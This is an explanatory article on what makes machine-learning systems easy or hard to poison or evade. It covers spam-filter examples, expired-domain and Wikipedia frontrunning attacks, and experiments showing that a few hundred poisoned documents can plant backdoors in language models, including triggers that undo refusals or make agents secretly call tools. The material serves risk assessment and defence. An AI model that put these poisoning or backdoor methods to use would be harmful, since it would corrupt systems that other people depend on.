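# What makes a machine-learning system easy or hard to attack: training data, labels, validation and retraining

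## Why the same attack is easy on one system and impossible on another

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a spam filter, an engineer collects thousands of old emails, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and runs a training algorithm that adjusts a mathematical model until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished model then sorts new, unlabelled emails. Malware detectors and fraud alerts are built the same way.

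People can attack a machine-learning system in two broad ways. They can tamper with the training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing, or they can look for an input that the trained model gets wrong. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these attacks, produced more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Many of these papers assume the attacker has some access, such as the ability to place a few hundred examples in the training set, and then measure how often the attack works.

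On a real system, nobody grants the attacker that access. Whether an attacker has it depends on the pipeline and the threat actor. The pipeline is the whole process of collecting data, labelling it, checking it, training the model, deploying it and serving predictions. The threat actor is the person or group whose access is being considered, such as a customer or an employee. A feasibility factor is any property of the pipeline, or of the threat actor's access to it, that makes an attack easier or harder.

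### A pipeline from end to end

A company that provides email to the public and trains its own spam filter starts by storing messages that arrive in its customers' mailboxes. Anyone with an email account can add to this store by sending a message, but only staff can read all of it or delete from it. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a spammer chooses every word of a message but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time, and has no control over the information that mail relays attach on the way.

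Suppose the company takes its labels from a "report spam" button. Every customer can then label messages directly, while an outsider can only send messages and hope that recipients report them, or that they don't. If the company pays its own staff to label messages instead, customers can no longer do so.

Before training, the company may validate its data by throwing out duplicates, mail from blacklisted senders and messages that look different from the rest. An outsider can't change these rules, but one who knows or guesses them can write messages that pass.

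The training algorithm then produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Staff can alter the code or the weights, and someone who maintains a software library the company uses might be able to as well. An outsider normally sees none of this. Because spam changes, the company retrains the model from time to time. It may retrain from scratch, starting a new model from random weights, or fine-tune, continuing to train the old model, usually on newer messages. It also has to choose a data window, the stretch of past mail that each retraining uses.

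Finally, the company runs the model on incoming mail, perhaps after another set of checks on each message (inference-time validation). Anyone can now supply an input, but how much they see of the result varies. A spammer who opens a mailbox with the same company can send test messages to it and see which ones land in the spam folder. A service that returned a numerical spam score would reveal much more.

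NIST lists six capabilities an attacker may have: control over the training data, the labels, the model's weights, the source code, or the inputs at deployment, and the ability to query the model. An attacker who can see the training data or the weights but not change them may still use them to build a stronger attack.

### The attacks

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It comes in several forms, and the spam filter can illustrate all of them.

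Availability poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues built such an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. The attacker sends emails containing a huge number of different words, up to an entire dictionary. Recipients mark these emails as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. The user is then likely to switch the filter off, which lets the attacker's spam through.

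Targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen inputs. For example, a dishonest firm might want to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. It sends the customer junk messages containing words that the bid will probably use. Once the customer's spam filter has trained on those messages, it puts the bid in the spam folder, while most other mail arrives as usual.

Backdoor poisoning causes errors only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or phrase chosen by the attacker. A spammer with a few hundred mailboxes on the service could send them messages containing an odd phrase and mark every one as legitimate. Spam containing that phrase would later get through. The attacker therefore has to control both the training data and the input, and according to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require both.

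Clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example carries a label that looks correct, can serve any of these ends. The spammer might send a genuine newsletter with the odd phrase in the footer. When readers correctly mark it as legitimate, the filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate email.

Evasion alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output, without interfering with training. An example is writing "fr3e m0ney" to get past a word-based filter.

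### Feasibility and attack success rate

Feasibility is whether a particular threat actor can carry out the attack on a particular system. It is easy to confuse with the attack success rate, the figure that papers usually report, which is how often the attack has its intended effect once it is carried out.

Suppose a factory uses a camera and a model to reject bad welds, and a published backdoor attack has a 99% success rate on models of that kind, provided the attacker can slip marked photographs into the training set and later put the same mark on a weld. The factory trains only on pictures from its own cameras, sent over a closed network, and its own inspectors label them. If an outsider has one chance in a thousand of getting the photographs in, the chance that the whole attack works is 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.1%. The contractor who services the cameras might have one chance in two of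 getting them in, so the same attack, with the same 99% success rate, would have about a 50% chance of working.

An evasion attack that works only 30% of the time can be repeated against a public service that anyone may query without limit. If the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Ranking threats by published success rate would put the backdoor attack first, although the evasion attack is more likely to succeed, even when the contractor attempts the backdoor.

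*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for assessing the risk of attacks on machine-learning systems, keeps the two quantities separate. It scores feasibility for one named threat actor at a time, and if any factor that an attack needs scores zero, the attack's risk is also zero.

### Where the idea came from

Huang and colleagues had already made the point in 2011 that access depends on the application. They compared SpamBayes with a detector that monitored traffic on Abilene, a US backbone network, for signs of denial-of-service attacks.

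SpamBayes was meant for individuals and small organisations. Its users had no reason to corrupt their own filter, so an attacker who wanted wrong labels would have to trick them. It is hard to trick someone into marking spam as legitimate, but much easier to get them to mark a scrambled, peculiar message as spam. The researchers therefore set aside attacks that need spam with a "legitimate" label and built the dictionary attack instead. They add in a footnote that webmail is very different, because many of a service's users may be malicious and may mislabel messages on purpose. An attack that was unrealistic against the desktop filter therefore becomes realistic once strangers can open accounts, even though the learning algorithm is the same.

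The network detector used no labels, which removed that obstacle for the attacker but left others. Each data point recorded the traffic on 54 links during a slice of time, and an attacker could add junk traffic but could not remove other people's traffic or exceed a link's capacity. The useful measure of an attack on the network was therefore how far the traffic had to shift, rather than the number of messages needed, as it was for the spam filter. An attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry, and who raised average link traffic by 10%, increased the share of later attacks that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

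Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, turned observations like these into a checklist. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- Features: which of the attributes that the model uses does the attacker know?
- Algorithms: how much does the attacker know about the learning algorithm and its settings?
- Instances: which of the training examples does the attacker have?
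- Leverage: which features can the attacker modify?

Features, algorithms and instances describe what an attacker knows about a system, while leverage describes what the attacker can control. For example, one system predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, partly from tweets. An attacker can post tweets but can't edit the vulnerability databases that supply the system's other features. Similarly, a malware author may supply a sample for a detector's training set, but the engineers who train the detector decide its label. Earlier targeted poisoning attacks had assumed that the attacker controlled both the sample and its label.

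The team then tested attackers with less than full knowledge or control. The attacker prepares the attack on a substitute model, built from whatever is available, and the researchers try the result on the real one. For an evasion attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits, full knowledge and control gave 80% success on both models. When the attacker could not see the outer border of the images, which held 32% of the features, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on the substitute but only 3% of the time on the real model. Leverage, the share of the image an attacker could alter, behaved more like a threshold. Attackers who could alter 18% of the image succeeded 4% of the time, and those who could alter 41% succeeded 34% of the time, but those who could alter 62% succeeded 80% of the time, the same rate as with full control.

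Limiting the attacker had more mixed effects on poisoning. Against an Android malware detector, the team's clean-label attack worked half the time with full knowledge and 3% of the time when the attacker knew only a fifth of the features. Against an image classifier, preventing the attacker from altering part of each picture did not reduce the success rate, which ranged from 70% to 78%, compared with 70% for an unrestricted attacker. The researchers attribute this to smaller changes making the poison less conspicuous. Whether a restriction hinders an attack therefore has to be tested on the system in question.

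These results also make it harder to separate feasibility from success rate. An attacker with poor access may still be able to launch an attack but succeed far less often than the published rate, so a success rate measured with full access is a poor guide to what a weaker attacker would achieve.

In ordinary security engineering, the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, uses "attack potential" to mean the effort an attack requires. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. An attack that takes a day, needs no expertise and uses standard tools scores almost nothing, while one that takes more than six months scores 19 points for time alone. A total of 9 or less counts as Basic and 25 or more as Beyond High.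 According to the document, the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting.

That table has no point value for a window of opportunity of "none", which means the attack path is not exploitable, however skilled the attacker. The example given is a key that its owner changes every week when the attack takes two weeks. An attacker who needs two weeks to study a model can face a similar problem if its owner replaces it every week and the new model differs enough from the old.

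Car makers have a related standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Its final draft, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2021), expresses risk in terms of impact and attack feasibility, and defines attack feasibility as "the ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding set of actions". Assessors rate the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that "high" means the attack takes little effort. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025) note that the standard leaves the method open but recommends several, including attack potential and the exploitability part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws.

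The car standard's definition of feasibility includes the word "successfully", which causes no problem for many conventional attacks. A thief who copies the right key, for example, opens the door. But an attacker can complete every step of a poisoning attack, see the poison enter the training set, and still find that the retrained model classifies the target correctly. This is a good reason to replace the car standard's single number with two for machine learning, one for how feasible the steps are and one for how likely they are to work.

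### Six factors

The questionnaire in *FRAME* has eighteen questions about a system's security, including how much feedback the model gives and how well the owner protects its weights. Six of them cover factors that an organisation largely controls: how it gathers, labels, checks and refreshes its data.

| Factor | What to ask | Attacks it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Control of training data | Can this threat actor add or change examples that the model learns from? | All data poisoning |
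| Control of labels | Can this threat actor set the labels, or sway the people who do? | Poisoning that relies on wrong labels; clean-label poisoning does without |
| Training-data validation | What does the operator reject or repair before training? | All data poisoning |
| Retraining frequency | How soon do new examples reach the model, and how long do they stay in the data window? | All data poisoning |
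| Retraining from scratch or fine-tuning | Does the new model start from the old one's weights? | All data poisoning |
| Inference-time validation | What does the operator check before an input reaches the model? | Evasion, and backdoors when the trigger arrives |

The last column broadly follows the mapping that Shapira and colleagues drew up with help from specialists. Evasion depends on none of the five factors that concern training, so a company that completely secures its training data is still just as exposed to misspelled spam. The mapping leaves out an indirect effect of retraining, which can replace the model that an evasion attacker has been studying. A backdoor has to get past the checks on training data and then the checks on inputs, so a threat actor who can get past only one of them cannot use it.

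## Control of training data: ways in and how much is needed

To poison a model, an attacker needs a way to get enough poisoned examples into its training set. Until recently, researchers usually expressed the amount needed as a percentage of the training data. Even a small percentage of a modern language model's training data is a lot of text, so poisoning these models looked impractical for most outsiders. In experiments since 2025, however, some backdoors needed only a few hundred poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data there was.

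### Six ways in

| Way in | What the threat actor needs | What limits the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | A website, an expired domain name or a comment box | Crawlers may miss the page, and filters may discard it |
| User submissions | An account, or just an email address | Limits per account, moderation, and labels that the operator may set |
| Sensors and network traffic | Physical presence, or the ability to send traffic | The attacker can add to the record but rarely edit or delete it |
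| Hired contractors | A job collecting or writing examples | Each person's share of the work, and any review of it |
| Insiders | Write access to the data or the training code | Access controls and logs, but hardly any limit on quantity |
| Federated learning | One or more participating devices | Averaging over all devices, and caps on each device's influence |

An attacker who poisons data through a sensor is limited to what the sensor can record. With a road camera, for example, the attacker can put an object in front of the lens but can't retouch the stored pictures. Similarly, the attacker in Huang and colleagues' network study could add traffic but not remove anyone else's.

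AI companies often pay outside contractors to write fine-tuning examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that attackers could infiltrate this workforce, but say researchers know less about how practical this is than about poisoning the web. Fine-tuning sets are small, so even one contractor's examples could matter. If fifty people write 50,000 examples, each supplies about 1,000, which would have been enough for some of the attacks described below.

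Insiders differ from outsiders mainly in how much of the training data they can poison. Most papers test poisoning rates of 5% or lower because an outsider has to keep the poison inconspicuous. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder does not need to hide it and can poison most or all of the data. A defence that works at 5% may therefore fail against an insider.

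### Federated learning

In federated learning, many users' devices train one shared model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to a group of devices. Each device trains it further on the data it holds, such as messages typed on a phone, and returns only the change in the weights. The server averages the changes, applies the result to the model and starts another round.

In federated learning, anyone who owns a participating device controls its training data and labels, and may be able to tamper with its training code. The operator can't inspect the examples, because they never leave the device. But the server averages the model changes that devices send, so if 1,000 devices take part in a round and count equally, each has a thousandth of the influence. An attacker can compensate by multiplying its change by 1,000, but the server can cap the size of any single change.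 The attacker then needs many devices or many rounds.

A cap of this kind does little against poison that reaches honest users, for instance in text that many people receive. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites experiments that spread poison across the devices of honest participants. With less than 10% of the training data poisoned, backdoors in language models worked more than 85% of the time, and defences built to catch malicious participants missed them. However, most outsiders could supply far less than several per cent of the data on users' devices.

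### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers about the effects of poisoned training data, but few about how an attacker would get it into a dataset scraped from the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two weaknesses in how people distributed such datasets.

Split-view poisoning can affect image datasets that contain links instead of the pictures themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures, perhaps years after its makers collected the links. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire. Whoever buys an expired domain can choose which pictures later downloaders receive from it, while the captions stay the same.

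At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.02% to 0.79%. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already hosted on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

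The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To check that the poison would work, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing images whose captions already suited the attack. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. In a separate test, they got a filter for explicit images to flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

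The other weakness, frontrunning, concerned Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a randomly timed edit is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. But the snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the team could usually predict to within half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot for good, even if a volunteer soon reverts it.

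The team estimated from past edits and reversions, without editing any pages, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Editing limits and bans would reduce this in practice. Wikipedias in other languages were often easier targets, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3% poisonable.

To stop split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash with every link. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes with any change to the file, so the download tool can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the team added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool.

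The hash check also rejects usable images, because a picture fails it even if a website has merely resized it. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper have no hashes.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that it can include later corrections. They estimated that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers revert from 50% to 90%. They told Wikipedia about the problem, and its researchers acknowledged it.

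Both attacks are now partly out of date. Developers of language models take most of their text from Common Crawl, a web archive that stores the pages themselves, so buying an expired domain doesn't change an old copy. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a recent open training set, and Wikipedia only 0.067%. But an attacker can still publish something and wait for Common Crawl to copy it. Carlini and colleagues had no good fix for this, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and nobody reverts bad edits across the whole web.

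### From a web page to the training set

Most of what people publish never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker used software to post comments on other people's websites. They split the journey into three steps and multiplied the probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

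= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first number, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers, averaging about 37 words, and ran software that strips out menus and other clutter. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. Finally, they applied the filters from Dolma 3. Rules on length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that were still left. Removing duplicates made no difference.

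The result is about one page in 750, so an attacker who picked crawled pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. But most of those pages don't accept comments. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped them would have to post about 6,300 comments, which is not many for automated software.

These estimates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. The researchers tested only one developer's filters and posted nothing on live websites, so the estimates don't account for spam protection. They also found that online advertisements fail completely as a way in. The ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, so their text never appears in the pages that Common Crawl saves.

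Some people already feed bad data to crawlers on purpose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that opponents of AI companies have built. Poison Fountain generates code and technical text with deliberate mistakes, and Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. The researchers checked eight public addresses that served such material. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of them and none from the other five. One of those five blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its pages in the visitor's browser, so the crawler saved them without their content.

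How much then survived depended on the filters. Three public sets of filters let through 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text. Its code would get through much more often than its text if someone uploaded it to a public repository. The filters of a well-known code dataset let through 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

Zhang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a published training set built from Common Crawl. The two crawls they searched had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. Planted junk has therefore reached a real training set. But the page was nonsense with no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, and the team did not measure its effect on any model.

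### The 250-document experiment

Earlier work on poisoning a language model's pretraining (its initial training) assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker needs more poisoned text to attack them. In a training set of 260 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

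The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination.

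Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. It also worked with 500 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens at 600 million parameters and only 0.00016% at 13 billion. The backdoor began working at a similar point in training for all sizes.

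To vary the conditions with less computation, the team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point of its original training. This time the poison taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poison rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar success once the model had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

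Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger phrase. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave the same result.

In the Llama experiment, the extra clean examples were harmless requests, and the number of harmful requests paired with a refusal always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data doesn't weaken the attack, but not what happens when a developer adds many more refusals.

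Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. After teaching Pythia to switch languages, the researchers trained it on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate fell at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They had only three mixtures to compare and didn't claim to know why. In a separate experiment, they poisoned Pythia almost at the end of its training and ran the last thousand or so steps on clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the one before. Clean training also helped the attacker by making accidental discovery less likely. Right after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too, but this soon stopped.

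The well-known figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment with several limits. The behaviours it tested, producing gibberish and switching languages, are simple. Its largest model is far smaller than today's largest. The pretraining backdoors did not survive the later fine-tuning that the team tried. The researchers also put the poison into the training data themselves, whereas an attacker on the web would have to publish many more than 250 documents for that many to reach the training data.

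The documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens. A 37-word comment on someone else's page contains far less poisoned text, so the figure of 6,300 comments may be much too low. In a separate test of comments, Graf and colleagues trained models on text that praised one company over its rival. When this text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the praised company in 63.7% of cases, up from 52.5%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference shrank to about two percentage points.

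More complicated behaviour appears to need more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent that operates a computer run a command chosen by the attacker. Measured after a full course of clean training, 250 poisoned documents had no effect on models of any size. The attack needed far more, although the team ran each low-dose experiment only once.

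### Poison rate and poison count

The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, and the poison count is the number of poisoned examples. A developer can lower the rate by adding clean data, but this doesn't change the count.

A simplified calculation suggests when each one governs. Training settles when the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. Suppose that each of n clean examples pulls the model towards the right answer with average strength c, and each of p poisoned examples pulls it towards the wrong answer with strength at most g. The poison can hold the model at the wrong answer only if

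p × g ≥ n × c, which means p / n ≥ c / g.

When the clean examples affect the behaviour the attacker wants to change, c is well above zero. Doubling the clean data then doubles the poison needed, so the attack's success depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. This applies to an attacker who wants a spam filter to misjudge ordinary messages, because every legitimate email in the training set counteracts the poison.

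Clean data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it teaches the model almost nothing about what should follow the trigger. That makes c close to zero, and n hardly matters. The attacker still needs enough examples for the model to learn the association, which would explain a threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The calculation is only a rough guide for large language models, which usually finish training before the pulls balance.

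Other fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, each meant to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. The researchers varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Success did not rise or fall steadily with the poisoned share of the data. The number needed was several times the 250 in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment, so that figure doesn't carry over from one attack to another.

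Reporting only a rate can also make an attack look harder than it is. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* studies small add-ons that people train and share to adapt a language model. In that study, a backdoor became reliable when 4.2% of the training examples were poisoned. An attacker could not realistically poison that much of the web, but in a small fine-tuning set it was only about 23 examples. Backdooring a larger model took no more than 15.

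Adding clean data sometimes makes poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

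They suggest this happens because the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model can't learn from those lists which one goes with the German. The clean lists have the same task without the name, and this contrast points to the name as the trigger. Unrelated clean data alone did not produce the effect, and a minimum number of poisoned lists was still needed. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

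The same thing happened in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues marked 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then mistook other patched digits for a 7 in 9.8% of cases. When they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%.

For most image models, it is harder to separate the effect of the poison rate from that of the number of poisoned examples, because researchers usually keep the size of the training set fixed, so lowering one lowers the other. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three backdoors in a model that answers questions about pictures worked almost every time at a poison rate of 50% and never at 0.1%, but either the lower rate or the smaller number of poisoned examples could explain the difference.

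The number of poisoned images may matter for some image models as well. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier attack that needed roughly 300 images in a dataset of 3 million captioned images, or about 0.01%. Their own attack used 1,000 images in LAION-400M, a dataset more than 100 times larger. That is about three times as many images at one-fortieth of the rate. The two attacks also differed in other respects, including control over the captions, so the comparison is at most weak evidence.

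The same number of poisoned examples can produce very different success rates, depending on which examples the attacker uses. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which poisoned examples they used. Across three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most studies pick their poisoned examples at random, which can make a model look much safer than it is against an attacker who chooses carefully. Choosing well takes resources, however, and the team's method used a few hundred rounds of fine-tuning and testing to learn what makes a good set.

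### Some targets are much harder than others

The amount of poison an attacker needs for targeted poisoning depends heavily on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026), using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They tried to make a classifier assign each of 100 test photographs of planes to each of the nine wrong categories. They slightly changed 1% of the 50,000 training images and left the labels alone.

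The average success rate was 79%, but it varied widely across the 900 combinations of photograph and wrong category. The attack worked in all eight trials for 59% of the combinations and in less than 40% of trials for 17% of them. These figures are for an attacker who knows the training data and the model's design, so an outsider without that knowledge would do worse.

Without running any attacks, the researchers could predict which photographs would be hard to attack. They trained models on clean data many times and recorded how consistently each photograph received the right label during training. Photographs that the models classified correctly almost throughout were harder to attack, with average success as low as 47% for some wrong categories, compared with 94% for photographs whose predicted label kept changing. For a finer prediction, the researchers used a theorem that gives a minimum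 poison rate for each target and wrong category, based on the same balance of pulls as the calculation above.

A published average success rate understates the danger from an attacker who will settle for any target, because that attacker can pick an easy one. But many attackers can't choose their target. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to misidentify a particular person, for example, has to use that person's photograph as it is.

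The differences are also large between groups of people in tabular data. The online article *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* describes attacks on a simple classifier that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each attack targeted a group of lower earners defined by characteristics such as education, occupation and marital status, and added poisoned records until the classifier misclassified at least half of the group. This took 1,490 records for people who had never married and 281 for divorced people in craft and repair jobs, although the clean classifier had been equally accurate on both groups.

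Experiments with artificial data suggest why. The researchers generated two clusters of points, one for each category, and attacked different groups of points within them. A group at the edge of a cluster was easy to attack because the boundary between the categories could shift to take in that group and little else. A group in the middle was surrounded by points of the same category, so moving the boundary past it meant misclassifying many of them too, and their correct labels counteracted the shift. One such group took more than 800 poisoned points. When the two clusters overlapped heavily or many labels were wrong to begin with, every group was easy to attack because the clean data did little to keep the boundary in place.

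## Control of labels, and attacks that do without it

An attacker who gets examples into a training set can't always choose their labels. Someone who slips a doctored app into a malware detector's training set wants it labelled harmless, but an analyst or an antivirus program assigns the label. Other attackers control only the labels, such as a crowd worker who is paid to label photographs but can't alter them. Researchers have built working attacks for both situations, so denying an attacker control of the labels rarely rules out poisoning. How much harder it makes the attack depends on where the labels come from and how the model learns from them.

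### Where labels come from

| Source of labels | Example | Who can influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Crowd workers who name the object in a photograph | Anyone who signs up for the work, within their share of it |
| Staff and experts | Inspectors who grade welds | Insiders; outsiders only by submitting misleading examples |
| Users | A "report spam" button, or ratings of a chatbot's answers | Anyone with an account |
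| Other software | Antivirus engines, or a larger model that labels data for a smaller one | Whoever controls the software, and anyone who can fool it |
| Public records | Published reports of data breaches | People who file or publish the records |
| The data itself | The next word of a text, or the caption of a picture | Whoever writes the text |

Training sets are large, so crowd workers often label them. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled the more than 14 million images in the ImageNet dataset. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, point out that such workers are anonymous and make many honest mistakes, so colluding workers could hide deliberate errors among the honest ones.

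Software that assigns labels has a different weakness, because an attacker can often test it. The Android malware detector that Suciu and colleagues attacked took its labels from ten antivirus engines, and counted an app as malicious if at least two flagged it. The researchers built more than 19,000 poison apps and submitted them to the same engines, and 89% got the "harmless" label that the attack needed. A real attacker could run this test in advance and release only the apps that pass.

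Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to influence the label. In the tweet-based system for predicting which software flaws criminals will exploit, the label depends on whether someone has published working exploit code. An attacker can therefore post misleading tweets about flaws that have no published exploit, knowing that the labels won't change.

### Label flipping

Label flipping changes the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. Suppose a spam filter uses only the number of links in an email. It computes the average for legitimate mail and the average for spam, then assigns each new email to the class with the closer average. The training set has three legitimate emails, with 1, 2 and 3 links, and three spam emails, with 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 5 links, and the filter blocks an email with 6.

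An attacker who wants the email with 6 links to get through relabels the spam emails with 7 and 8 links as legitimate. The legitimate average rises to (1 + 2 + 3 + 7 + 8) / 5 = 4.2, and the spam average, now based on one email, rises to 9. The boundary moves to 6.6, and the email gets through. If the attacker had relabelled the emails with 8 and 9 links instead, the averages would have been 4.6 and 7, the boundary would have been 5.8, and the filter would still have blocked the email with 6 links.

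Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped labels at random in a set of 8,000 handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear model, fell from 90% to 83%. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. Random flips are therefore a weak attack on some models, even when the attacker controls a fifth of the labels.

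A careful attacker aims at one prediction. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how few labels such an attacker would have to change. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is positive. For a target x_t and the label y_t that the attacker wants it to get, the quantity they compute is

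r = the smallest number of training labels that a linear classifier can disagree with while giving x_t the label y_t.

If the attacker changes exactly those labels, some classifier fits the whole poisoned training set and misclassifies the target. The attacker needs to know only that the victim uses a linear classifier.

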